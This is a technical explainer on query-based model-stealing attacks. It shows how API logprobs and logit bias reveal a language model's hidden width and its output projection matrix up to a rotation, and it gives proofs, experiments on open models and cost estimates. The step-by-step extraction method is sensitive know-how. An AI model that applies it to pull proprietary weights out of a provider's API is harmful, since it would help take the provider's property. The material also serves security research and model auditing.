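# Why query attacks recover a language model's output projection layer only up to a symmetry

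## The output projection layer and what an API reveals about it

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that its developer sets by training. Companies that sell access to their models usually keep the weights secret. Customers send text to an application programming interface (API) and get text back, sometimes with probabilities attached. Model stealing means trying to work out the weights from the API's responses alone.

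Until 2024, attacks that recovered exact weights worked only on small networks of a simple type. In March of that year, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) described an attack that recovers the last weight matrix of a commercial language model through its API. The attack recovers this matrix only "up to symmetries", which means the attacker gets the true matrix multiplied by an unknown second matrix. More computation can narrow down what the second matrix could be, but some of the ambiguity is mathematically impossible to remove.

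Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they were more interested in using it to audit providers, for instance to detect an unannounced change of model. In 2021, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had already extracted the private final layer of models whose earlier layers were public, and Carlini and colleagues describe their own procedure as quite similar.

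### From a prompt to probabilities

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. The number of different tokens a model can output is its vocabulary size, l. Given a prompt p, all the layers except the last compute the hidden state g(p), a list of h numbers. The length h is the model's hidden dimension, or width.

The last layer turns the hidden state into one score per token. It does so with the output projection matrix W, a table of weights with l rows and h columns. Each token has its own row. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in that token's row and adds up the products. These raw scores are the logits, and in matrix notation the whole list of l logits is

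z = W g(p).

The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token's logprob is the natural logarithm of its probability.

In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and suppose some prompt produces the hidden state (2, 1). The logits are 2, 1 and 3. Softmax gives probabilities of about 24%, 9% and 67%, and the logprobs are −1.41, −2.41 and −0.41.

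Real models have far more tokens than hidden dimensions. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists the sizes for a range of open models: DeepSeek-V3 has 129,280 tokens and a width of 7,168, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B has 248,320 tokens and a width of 2,560. W is therefore a very tall, thin matrix, with about 927 million entries in DeepSeek-V3. (The literature has several names for it, among them the unembedding matrix, the softmax matrix and the embedding projection matrix. Finlayson and colleagues also write d for h and v for l.)

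### What an outsider can see

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full logit vectors. Several did offer two options that together come close.

One API option returns the logprobs of the few most likely tokens. OpenAI allows up to 20 tokens per position (*Create chat completion*), as does Google for its Gemini models on Vertex AI. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), the model labels a lukewarm restaurant review. "Neutral" gets a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of about 98%, while "Positive" gets −4.8219, or 0.8%.

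The other option, logit bias, lets the user add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token before sampling. Developers use it to ban or encourage words. In OpenAI's example, a bias of −100 on the token "time" makes the model less likely to continue "Once upon a" with that word.

An attacker can use logit bias to drag any token, however unlikely, into the short list of tokens whose logprobs the API returns. Take the most likely token for a prompt as a reference, R. Add a large bias B to some other token i, so that both appear in the list, and call their logprobs y_R and y_i. Softmax subtracts the same quantity from every logit in a response, so that quantity cancels when the attacker takes a difference:

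z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Carlini and colleagues print this formula with the sign of B reversed, but their definitions lead to the version here. If the API returns five logprobs, one query yields four such differences. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt.

These differences leave one number per prompt undetermined, because adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability. Attackers usually remove the constant by subtracting the average from each value. In the toy model, the logits 2, 1, 3 and the logprobs −1.41, −2.41, −0.41 both become 0, −1, 1. An attacker who stacked raw logprobs would usually count one dimension too many in the argument below, because each response has its own constant. Subtracting the average also loses a little information about W, because adding a constant to a whole column of W changes no probability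 either. By convention, attackers recover the version of W whose columns each average zero.

OpenAI responded to the attack by stopping logit bias from affecting the logprobs that its API returns. The company's newest models do not support the logprobs parameter, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. Anthropic's API ignores requests for logprobs and logit bias when they arrive in OpenAI's format, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. An attacker's access to logits thus depends on the API's design. Linear algebra determines what an attacker can learn from the logits, and this is easiest to analyze by supposing that the attacker sees complete logit vectors.

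### Why the answers give away the width

In the toy model, the third logit equals the sum of the other two for every prompt, because the third row of W is the sum of the other two rows. So the logit vectors all lie on one plane, even though each has three entries.

At full scale, too, every logit vector is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, with the entries of the hidden state as the weights. Each logit vector has l entries, but all the vectors lie in the column space of W, which has only h dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues call this space the model's "image" and use it as a signature, because two different models almost never have the same one.

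To measure the dimension of this space, the attacker sends n different prompts and places the resulting logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, with l rows and n columns. If H is the matrix whose columns are the n hidden states, then

Q = W H.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Lemma 4.1 of Carlini and colleagues states that the rank of Q is at most h, and is exactly h if W and H both have rank h. The upper bound holds because a product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and W has only h columns.

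Both conditions are mild. W has rank below h only if one of its h columns is a weighted sum of the others, which is very unlikely when each column has a hundred thousand entries. H has rank below h if the attacker has sent fewer than h prompts, or if the hidden states all lie in a space of fewer than h dimensions. Many models apply LayerNorm just before W, and LayerNorm begins by subtracting the vector's mean, which removes one dimension. That alone would make the attacker's answer one too low. In the models that Carlini and colleagues surveyed, however, LayerNorm also adds a learned constant vector at the end, which restores the missing dimension. If the hidden states occupy a smaller space for some other reason, the attack returns the dimension of that space instead of h, and the attacker can't tell this from the output.

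The attacker sends prompts until every new logit vector is a weighted sum of earlier ones, then counts how many were independent. This count doesn't require all l logits. Barring an unlucky choice, the logits for any subset of more than h tokens are enough.

### Recovering the matrix, up to an unknown factor

Computers round numbers, so in practice no column of Q is an exact weighted sum of the others. Attackers therefore estimate the rank with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation that also recovers the output projection matrix up to a symmetry.

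The n logit vectors form a cloud of points in l-dimensional space. The SVD finds the direction in which the cloud extends furthest from the origin, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to all those already found. The size of the cloud along each direction is a singular value. If the cloud occupies only h dimensions, h of the singular values are substantial and the rest are rounding error. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) found that the singular values for a toy model of width 64 fell by fourteen orders of magnitude right after the 64th. Carlini and colleagues estimate h as the position of the largest ratio between one singular value and the next.

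As a formula, the decomposition is Q = U Σ Vᵀ. After the attacker discards the rounding error, U has l rows and h columns, which are the directions. Σ is an h-by-h matrix with the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. V has n rows and h columns and satisfies VᵀV = I, the identity matrix. The recovery of W, part (i) of Lemma 4.2 in the paper, then takes three lines:

Q = W H (how the model produces logits)

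Q V = U Σ (the SVD, with both sides multiplied by V)

U Σ = W H V = W G, where G = H V.

The attacker can compute U Σ from the responses, and it equals W multiplied by an h-by-h matrix G. G is invertible because U Σ has rank h. But G depends on the hidden states H, which the API never returns, so the attacker cannot undo the multiplication to recover W.

In the toy model, two different matrices can give the same logits. If the rows of W become (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2), and the hidden state changes from (2, 1) to (1, 1), the logits are still 2, 1 and 3. The new matrix is the old one multiplied by an invertible matrix G, and the new hidden state is the old one multiplied by the inverse of G, so G and its inverse cancel. Knowing W only up to such a factor is called the linear ambiguity.

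Once the attacker knows the column space of W, only the h² entries of G remain unknown. For a model with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, that is about 51 million unknown entries, compared with 927 million in W. Knowing the column space also means that h logits of a new response are generally enough to calculate the others. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of API calls needed for a full output from 20,000 to about 800.

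Carlini and colleagues recover the output projection matrix W up to a linear transformation, although they call it "affine". An affine map multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. Lemma 4.2 adds no constant, and when they compare their result with the true weights, they fit only the matrix G that brings the two closest. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains, however, that the normalization step before W may include a learned bias vector, which makes the map from normalized vector to logits affine.

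### Two gaps with different causes

The SVD attack does not use the fact that the hidden states are constrained. Almost every current model has a final normalization layer, which rescales the hidden state to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If the gains are merged into the columns of W, the merged matrix acts on vectors that all have the same length. These vectors lie on a sphere, and the matrix maps them linearly to logits, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. An attacker who works out the ellipsoid's exact shape learns most of what was missing from G.

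If the attacker knows that the true hidden states in the toy model all have length √5, as (2, 1) does, they can rule out the alternative model with hidden state (1, 1), which has length √2. They can't rule out a model that swaps the two coordinates. The rows of W become (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the hidden state becomes (1, 2), which still has length √5 and still gives the logits 2, 1 and 3. Rotations and reflections such as this swap are called orthogonal transformations, and they preserve all lengths and angles. Under the orthogonal ambiguity, the merged matrix is known only up to one of these transformations, which leaves about h²/2 numbers undetermined, compared with h² under the linear ambiguity.

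The two ambiguities differ in how much data and computation an attack needs to reach them. The ellipsoid has roughly h²/2 unknown coefficients, and the fitting method of Carlini and colleagues needs about one logit vector for each. At a width of 4,096, that is about 8.4 million vectors, whereas the SVD attack needs slightly more than 4,096. The computing time grows as h⁶, so increasing the width from 64 to 4,096 multiplies it by about 69 billion. Carlini and colleagues call their method prohibitive for large production models, though a faster algorithm could change that.

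Carlini and colleagues proved that if W is rotated, the rest of a transformer's weights can always be adjusted to keep the outputs the same. Therefore, no algorithm can remove the orthogonal ambiguity for an attacker who sees only outputs.

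## Mathematical proof that the exact matrix cannot be recovered

An attack is a procedure that uses a model's answers to guess W. If two models have different output matrices but answer every prompt identically, the attack produces the same guess for both, and the guess is wrong for at least one of them. More queries or computing power cannot change this. Constructing such a pair therefore proves that no attack can always recover W exactly. Carlini and colleagues construct one in part (ii) of Lemma 4.2 for transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models.

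The three-token toy model gives the idea. Suppose this time that a normalization layer gives every hidden state a length of 1, and that some prompt produces the state (0.6, 0.8). Two different changes leave the logits for this prompt as they were:

| Version | Rows of W | Hidden state | Length of state | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 |
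| Quarter turn | (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 |
| Stretch | (0.5, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.44 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 |

A quarter turn rotates the hidden state and every row of the output matrix W by 90 degrees. A stretch doubles the state's first coordinate and halves the first column of W. Both leave the logits unchanged. If the model normalizes its hidden states to a fixed length, the attacker can rule out the stretch because it makes the state too long, but can't rule out the quarter turn because it preserves length.

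A rotated W is a real alternative only if the earlier layers can produce rotated hidden states for every possible prompt. The table leaves out how to adjust those layers, which is the hard part and takes up most of the proof.

### Adjusting the rest of the network

Take first a network without normalization, in which the layer just before W multiplies its input u by a matrix A. The hidden state is then A u. Let S be any invertible h-by-h matrix, and replace A with S A and W with W S⁻¹. The logits stay the same:

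(W S⁻¹)(S A u) = W A u.

Transformers are more complicated, because every layer contributes directly to the hidden state. A transformer keeps a running list of h numbers, the residual stream x, which starts as a vector for the input token (its embedding). Each block of the network multiplies the stream by a matrix M, puts the result through some nonlinear processing φ, multiplies by another matrix N, and adds the outcome back to the stream:

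new x = x + N φ(M x).

Changing only the last block would not rotate what the earlier blocks have already added. The proof therefore changes all of them. Every embedding e becomes S e, every M becomes M S⁻¹, and every N becomes S N. The stream in the second model then starts as S times the original stream, and each block keeps it that way:

S x + S N φ(M S⁻¹ S x) = S (x + N φ(M x)).

S cancels before it reaches φ, so the proof works however complicated φ is. For example, attention compares the current token with earlier ones using vectors it computes from M x, and those vectors are identical in the two models. At the end, the S⁻¹ in W S⁻¹ cancels the last S.

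So far any invertible S works, including the stretch. Normalization narrows the choice. Current transformers normalize the stream before each block reads it and again before W. In the version called RMSNorm, the first step is

n(x) = √h · x / ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, so the result always has length √h. For the cancellation to work, normalizing S x must give S times the normalized x. The first of these is √h · S x / ‖S x‖ and the second is √h · S x / ‖x‖. They agree for every x only if S preserves all lengths, which means that S is orthogonal (SᵀS = I).

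The learned gains come next. If D is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal, a block reads M D n(x). In the second model the block has to undo the gains, undo the rotation and put the gains back, so M becomes M D S⁻¹ D⁻¹:

(M D S⁻¹ D⁻¹) D S n(x) = M D n(x).

W changes by the same rule, to W D S⁻¹ D⁻¹. The only requirement is that no gain is exactly zero.

LayerNorm, the older alternative, also subtracts the mean. This removes the part of x along the all-ones vector, (1, 1, …, 1), so S must send that vector to itself or to its negative. The quarter turn fails because it sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1), but swapping the two coordinates is still allowed. The extra condition removes h − 1 of the h(h − 1)/2 free parameters of a general orthogonal matrix, which is a small fraction in a large model. If LayerNorm adds a learned vector β at the end, β becomes D S D⁻¹ β in the second model.

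Finally, real implementations add a small number ε under a square root so that they never divide by zero. The divisor becomes √(‖x‖²/h + ε), which still depends only on the length of x, and S preserves that. This completes the proof. (Readers who check it against the original will find two slips there. Carlini and colleagues print the LayerNorm condition as if S times the all-ones vector were a single number, and in the RMSNorm step they relate the second model's hidden state to itself instead of to the first model's.)

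Other researchers have confirmed the symmetry, and some use it. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, list how to adjust every weight matrix in a Llama-type model and prove that the outputs don't change. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, tested the transformations that only reorder coordinates and flip signs. Across seven models, the largest change in any logit was 0.000128, which is rounding error. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, where LayerNorm breaks the symmetry, logits changed by as much as 105.8. Two compression methods, SliceGPT and QuaRot, depend on the same rotational symmetry, and Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, use it to explain a faster training method.

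Rotation can also disguise a copied model. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and computed three similarity scores that other researchers had proposed for detecting copies. Vicuna scored between 0.99 and 1.0 against Llama 2. After a rotation and a change of gains, it scored between 0.09 and 0.16, about the same as unrelated models. (A test that Zhu and colleagues designed themselves still detected the copy.)

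### Why only a rotation stays hidden

The construction shows that, at best, an attacker can recover the matrix up to an unknown rotation or reflection. It doesn't show that they can recover that much, because there might be other pairs of models that give identical answers but aren't related by a rotation or reflection. Under mild conditions, no such pairs exist.

Let W and W′ be the merged output matrices of two models of the same width, with the gains already multiplied in, and suppose that the models give the same logits for every prompt. Suppose also that both matrices have rank h. Choose h prompts whose hidden states in the first model are linearly independent, and put the two models' hidden states for these prompts side by side as the columns of H and H′. Then

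W H = W′ H′, and so W = W′ S, where S = H′ H⁻¹.

S must be invertible, because otherwise W would have rank below h. So W′ = W S⁻¹. Substituting this into the equation for any other prompt shows that the second model's hidden state is always S times the first's, so the two models can differ only by the linear ambiguity.

Normalization gives hidden states the same fixed length in both models, so S preserves the length of every hidden state the first model can produce. If there are enough different hidden states, S must be orthogonal.

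In Lemma H.3, Carlini and colleagues assume only that the hidden states span all h dimensions, which is slightly too weak to guarantee that a matrix preserving their lengths is orthogonal. Suppose the toy model could produce just two hidden states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which span the plane. A matrix that sends them to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) preserves both lengths but is not orthogonal, because it changes the angle between them. A third hidden state at (0.6, 0.8) would rule out this matrix, which stretches that state to a length of about 1.26. In general, the attacker needs h(h + 1)/2 hidden states in sufficiently varied directions, or about 1.2 million at a width of 1,536. Khilar gives the correct condition, which is that the equations for fitting the ellipsoid have full rank. A language model accepts so many different prompts that this is probably easy to satisfy, unless its hidden states are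 confined in some unusual way.

Part of this result is older than the attack. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) adapt a 2021 theorem of Roeder and colleagues. Under their version, if two models of equal width have the same next-token probabilities and satisfy a condition called diversity, their hidden states must differ by an invertible matrix. Diversity means that the hidden states span all h dimensions, and that the differences between token vectors (the rows of W) do too. The paper also covers models that fail this condition, in which some parts of the hidden state never affect the output and an equivalent model can distort those parts in any way.

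An attacker with enough data and computing power can recover the merged output matrix up to a rotation or reflection, but cannot determine which one. The same reasoning applies to models with LayerNorm, within the h − 1 dimensions that remain after LayerNorm subtracts the mean.

W on its own is less determined. Zhu and colleagues let the second model have any nonzero gains, with W rescaled to compensate. For example, doubling a gain and halving the matching column of W changes no output. This is the stretch from the toy example, applied after the normalization instead of before it. An attacker doesn't need to recover W separately, because a copy of the model needs only the product of W and the gains.

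### What the attacker learns and what stays hidden

Under the linear ambiguity, the attacker knows the column space of W and every linear relation among token vectors. In the toy model, the third row is the sum of the first two in all three versions of the table. Parallel differences are also preserved. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". If that holds in the attacker's version of the matrix, it also holds in the true one. Lengths and angles can change. The inner product of the first and third token vectors (multiply matching coordinates and add) is 1 in the original toy model and 0.25 in the stretched one.

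Under the orthogonal ambiguity, the attacker knows all these inner products, because

(W Sᵀ)(W Sᵀ)ᵀ = W Sᵀ S Wᵀ = W Wᵀ.

After the quarter turn, the inner product of the first and third token vectors is still 1. The attacker can tell how long each token's vector is and how similar any two tokens' vectors are, but not what any single coordinate of the hidden state contains.

Softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits, so adding the same vector to every row of W changes no probability, but it can change these inner products. Adding (1, 0) to the rows of the toy model gives (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and the inner product of the first and third goes from 1 to 4. The attacker can therefore determine only the geometry of the differences between token vectors.

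The undetermined part of W is small compared with the whole matrix. Babbage-002, one of the OpenAI models that Carlini and colleagues attacked, has a width of h = 1,536. If its vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, as GPT-4's does, W has 153.6 million entries. The linear ambiguity leaves h² = 2.36 million numbers undetermined, or 1.5% of the total, while the orthogonal ambiguity leaves h(h − 1)/2 = 1.18 million, or 0.77%. The softmax shift adds another 1,536. For DeepSeek-V3, which is much wider relative to its vocabulary, the linear and orthogonal shares are 5.5% and 2.8%.

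A typical rotation changes every entry of babbage-002's matrix, so the attacker knows no individual entry.

### Knowledge that would break the symmetry

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters beyond what the answers reveal. An attacker who knows more may be able to rule out the rotated models.

Knowing the hidden states is enough to determine W exactly from the logits. In the 2021 attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, for example, the attacker could compute the hidden states H from the public early layers. If H contains h linearly independent hidden states and Q holds the corresponding logits, then W = Q H⁻¹. A rotated model would need different early layers from the published ones.

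An attacker might also estimate the rotation from a close relative of the secret model. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) align two separately trained models by finding the orthogonal matrix that brings their weights closest together, which is simple to compute with the SVD. An attacker who suspected that a commercial model was a fine-tuned version of an open one could try the same calculation on the stolen matrix and the open model's W. This would give only an estimate of the rotation, which would be better the less fine-tuning had changed W. The attacker would also need to be right about the model's origin, and a good fit would be weak evidence of that. When Zhu and colleagues tried to undo rotations with a similar fit, it also aligned models with no common origin.

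Carlini and colleagues suggest that the way companies store weights could offer another route to the exact matrix. Large production models usually store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only a grid of 16 or 256 different values. Most rotations would move the entries of W off this grid. In the toy model, all the entries are whole numbers, and rotating the matrix by 45 degrees produces entries such as 0.707. In principle, an attacker could search for the rotation that puts every entry back on the grid. Carlini and colleagues write that only one matrix would qualify, but if the grid is symmetric about zero, reordering the columns or flipping their signs also keeps the entries on it, as the quarter turn does. The remaining ambiguity would be finite and fairly harmless.

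The difficult part is the search, which is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Some public-key cryptography relies on similar problems being hard. Carlini and colleagues point out that particular cases may still be easy. If the provider stores the gains separately, the attacker faces a further obstacle, because the recovered W has the gains multiplied in, and those products need not lie on any grid.

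The proof also has a gap where models use a single matrix both as W and as the table of input embeddings. In the rotated model, the embedding table becomes W Sᵀ, while the output matrix becomes W D Sᵀ D′⁻¹, where D′ holds the new gains. The two are equal only if

D′ = S D Sᵀ,

and D′ has to be diagonal, because a normalization layer has one gain per coordinate and nothing else. If all the gains are equal, every rotation satisfies this. If they are 1 and 2, a quarter turn satisfies it by exchanging them, but a 45-degree turn gives a matrix with −0.5 off the diagonal, and no set of gains can reproduce that. So when the gains are unequal, most rotated models no longer share the matrix, and an attacker who knows that the real model does could exclude them. This is a deduction from the rules that Zhu and colleagues list, and it falls well short of an attack. Some other construction might close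 the gap, and even if none does, the attacker would still have to find the right rotation by working back through the whole network to the input embeddings.

The same equation explains why Sweeney's result appears to contradict that of Carlini and colleagues. Sweeney proves that an RMSNorm transformer with unequal gains allows only signed permutations, which are reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips. For LayerNorm, all the signs must flip together. Sweeney requires the state to rotate in the same way before and after the gains act on it, which again forces S D Sᵀ to be diagonal. Carlini and colleagues don't require this, because they let the next matrix absorb the mismatch. Sweeney's requirement is reasonable for carrying information about individual coordinates from one version of a model to another, but it doesn't apply to an attacker, who sees only outputs. Sweeney notes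 that the full set of rotations is allowed again once the neighboring weights absorb the gains.

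## Experiments on open-weight models: how close attacks come to the limit

Researchers run the attacks on open-weight models, whose weights are public, and compare the recovered matrix with the true one to see how close the attacks come to the limit set by the orthogonal ambiguity.

### The column space of six models

Carlini and colleagues ran the SVD attack on two models from each of three families, reading full logit vectors directly from the models:

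| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The error is the root mean square (RMS) difference between the entries of the recovered and true matrices. Random weights have an error of 2 × 10⁻², which is 33 to 667 times the errors in the table. (Carlini and colleagues put the range at 100 to 500.)

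GPT-2 Small is the only model whose recovered width is off by more than one. Over 10,000 prompts at the model's default numerical precision, its hidden states occupied only 757 directions. In 64-bit arithmetic all 768 directions appear, but the hidden states are much smaller along the last dozen or so. The attack therefore counts only the dimensions that remain detectable after rounding. However, storing LLaMA 7B's weights in 8-bit or 4-bit form did not matter, and the attack found the same width from the same number of queries.

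Carlini and colleagues computed the errors after fitting G with the true W, which an attacker doesn't have. A small error means that every column of W is nearly a weighted sum of the recovered columns, so the attack found the column space. The error doesn't measure anything else. In the three-token toy model, the stretched matrix and the quarter-turned matrix would both have an error of zero.

Fitting G does not by itself produce a close match to W. For LLaMA 7B, G has 16.8 million adjustable entries and W has 131 million, so a random matrix of the same shape as W would account for only about 13% of W's sum of squared entries after the same fit.

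An attacker can also tell from the logits which kind of normalization layer a model uses. Carlini and colleagues subtracted the average response from every response, which cancels the constant vector that LayerNorm adds at the end. The dimension of the space the responses span then drops by one if the model uses LayerNorm and stays the same if it uses RMSNorm. The test correctly separated GPT-2 and Pythia from LLaMA.

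### Fitting the ellipsoid

To get from the linear to the orthogonal ambiguity, the attacker fits the ellipsoid on which the logits lie. Let W be the merged output matrix, and choose units so that every normalized hidden state g has length 1. The attacker first reduces each logit vector z to h coordinates, x = Uᵀz, where U comes from the SVD. Then x = B g, where B = UᵀW is an unknown h-by-h matrix. Because g = B⁻¹x has length 1,

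xᵀ A x = 1, where A = (B⁻¹)ᵀ B⁻¹.

This ellipsoid equation is quadratic in the known vector x but linear in the entries of A, which the attacker wants to find. A is symmetric, so it has h(h + 1)/2 distinct unknown entries, and each response gives one equation.

Suppose that h = 2 and that the rows of B are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The hidden states (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) produce the points (2, 0), (1.2, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.6). The attacker sees only these points and looks for numbers a, b and c that satisfy

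a x₁² + 2b x₁x₂ + c x₂² = 1

for all three. The first point gives a = 1/4, and the other two then give b = 0 and c = 1. The points lie on an ellipse that is twice as wide as it is high. The rows of B must be (2, 0) and (0, 1), or those two rows after a rotation or reflection, such as (0, 2) and (−1, 0).

In higher dimensions, the attacker uses the Cholesky decomposition, a standard way to factor A into MᵀM. The merged matrix is then

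W = U M⁻¹ O

for some orthogonal matrix O. The ellipsoid can't determine O, because replacing M with O M leaves MᵀM unchanged.

If the normalization layer adds a constant vector, the ellipsoid's center c is no longer at the origin. Carlini and colleagues subtract one response from all the others, so that the ellipsoid passes through the origin. The equation becomes xᵀAx − 2dᵀx = 0, where d = Ac, and it is still linear in the unknowns A and d. They collect h(h + 1)/2 + h + 1 responses. Solving N linear equations in N unknowns takes about N³ steps, and here N is about h²/2, which explains the h⁶ running time.

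The method relies on five assumptions. Two are conventions that treat the gains as part of W and give each logit vector an average of zero. The other three could fail in a real model: the arithmetic must be precise enough to keep the hidden states on a sphere, the states must not all lie in a smaller subspace, and the small number ε in the normalization formula must be negligible. Carlini and colleagues supply a notebook in which the method works on Pythia-14M, which has a width of only 128, but they give no error figure.

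For an artificial model of width 64, Khilar aligned the recovered matrix with the true one using only a rotation and an overall scale factor. The remaining RMS error was 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of the computer's precision. Letting all 4,096 entries of G vary did not reduce the error. Alignment by rotation and scale is a stricter test than the one on the six models, because it can't undo a stretch that differs between directions.

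### A trained model

In their ICLR 2026 paper on signatures, Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipsoid method on a trained model with one million parameters and a width of 64.

Because of ε, normalized vectors are slightly too short, and the logits fall just inside the ellipsoid. On small models this sometimes broke the method of Carlini and colleagues, which fits any surface with a quadratic equation. With slightly misplaced points, the best fit may not be an ellipsoid, and then the Cholesky step fails. Finlayson and colleagues switched to an algorithm that considers only ellipsoids. It recovered the ellipsoid's center, orientation and axis lengths accurately, although the lengths were slightly too small, as expected. More responses improved the result until the error from ε dominated. On a randomly initialized model without ε, errors were below 10⁻¹⁵.

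This problem should shrink in larger models. Finlayson and colleagues compared the lengths of normalized vectors in a model of width 64 and a Llama 3 model of width 4,096, and found that the larger model's lengths were closer to the ideal value.

They also report recovering a "rotation", but the impossibility proof concerns a different one. Any matrix B can be factored as B = R Σ Vᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates the hidden state, Σ stretches it along the coordinate axes, and R rotates the result into its final orientation. The ellipsoid determines Σ and R, so the method can recover R, but V stays unknown.

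### The cost at full size

For commercial-scale models, all the figures are estimates. Finlayson and colleagues calculated the number of responses needed and priced them at OpenAI's rates of September 2025:

| Model | Width | Responses | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (estimated upper limit) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

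The last row is hypothetical, since anyone can download Llama 3. Costs grow slightly faster than h³, because the attacker needs about h²/2 responses and has to collect h logits for each, a few at a time.

Finlayson and colleagues measured how long their program took to fit ellipsoids of 8 to 256 dimensions on 64 CPUs. They fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the times and extended it to larger widths, which gave thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They warn readers to take this "with a grain of salt", and the extrapolation is long. Going from 256 dimensions to 8,192 multiplies h⁶ by about a billion, so at that rate a fit that took one minute at 256 dimensions would take about 2,000 years at 8,192.

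The estimate also applies only to one program on modest hardware. The method of Carlini and colleagues requires solving a system of linear equations, with 8.4 million unknowns at a width of 4,096. Standard elimination would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. The largest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ per second, so in principle they could finish in minutes if they could store the roughly 560 terabytes of coefficients. At a width of 8,192, the computation would take about seven hours and require about 9 petabytes of storage. This rough count assumes logits precise enough that small errors don't ruin the solution, but it suggests that some attackers could do the computation, though most could not.

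A faster algorithm would make a bigger difference. Known shortcuts for multiplying matrices lower the exponent in the running time from 6 to about 5.6, and Finlayson and colleagues note that no such shortcut could bring it below 4. They also tried graphics processors, which ran out of memory, and approximate methods, which gave very inaccurate ellipsoids. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, June 2026) still gives essentially this running time for the best known algorithm.

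Research on ellipsoid fitting outside AI has not supplied a faster attack either. *Ellipsoid fitting with the Cayley transform* (Melikechi and Dunson, 2023) presents a method that works well when points are bunched on one part of the surface, but it is slower than the fastest alternative and wasn't tested on language models. *Sharp Phase Transition for Ellipsoid Fitting* (de la Cerda, Potechin and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ellipsoid centered on the origin almost always exists through up to about h²/4 random points in h dimensions, and almost never through more. An attacker has a different problem, because they already know that an ellipsoid exists and need to find the right one.

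It may be possible to recover A by improving a guess step by step, without writing out the full system. Checking a guess against one response takes about h² operations, so one pass through all the responses takes about h⁴/2. At a width of 4,096, a single graphics processor could do that in seconds. The number of passes needed is unknown and could be enormous if the hidden states cover the sphere unevenly. The failed approximations are a reason to doubt that this method would work.

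### Token rankings without probabilities

The attacks so far need logits or logprobs. In their 2026 study, Finlayson and colleagues showed that the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, is enough to recover the column space approximately. (An API that lets users ban tokens reveals this order indirectly, since a user can keep banning the top token and see which comes next.)

The attack replaces each logit with the token's position in the ranking, subtracts the average position and applies the SVD. The singular values again give the width, and the leading directions approximate the column space of W.

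The justification uses correlations. Over many prompts, the positions show how strongly each pair of tokens rises and falls together. If the logits have a joint Gaussian distribution, the formula

ρ = 2 sin(π ρ_S / 6)

converts the correlation between ranks, ρ_S, into the correlation between logits, ρ. The table of all these correlations has rank h. If every token's logit also varies by the same amount across prompts, the table has the same column space as W. For weakly correlated tokens the formula is close to ρ = (π/3) ρ_S, so the attacker can skip the conversion.

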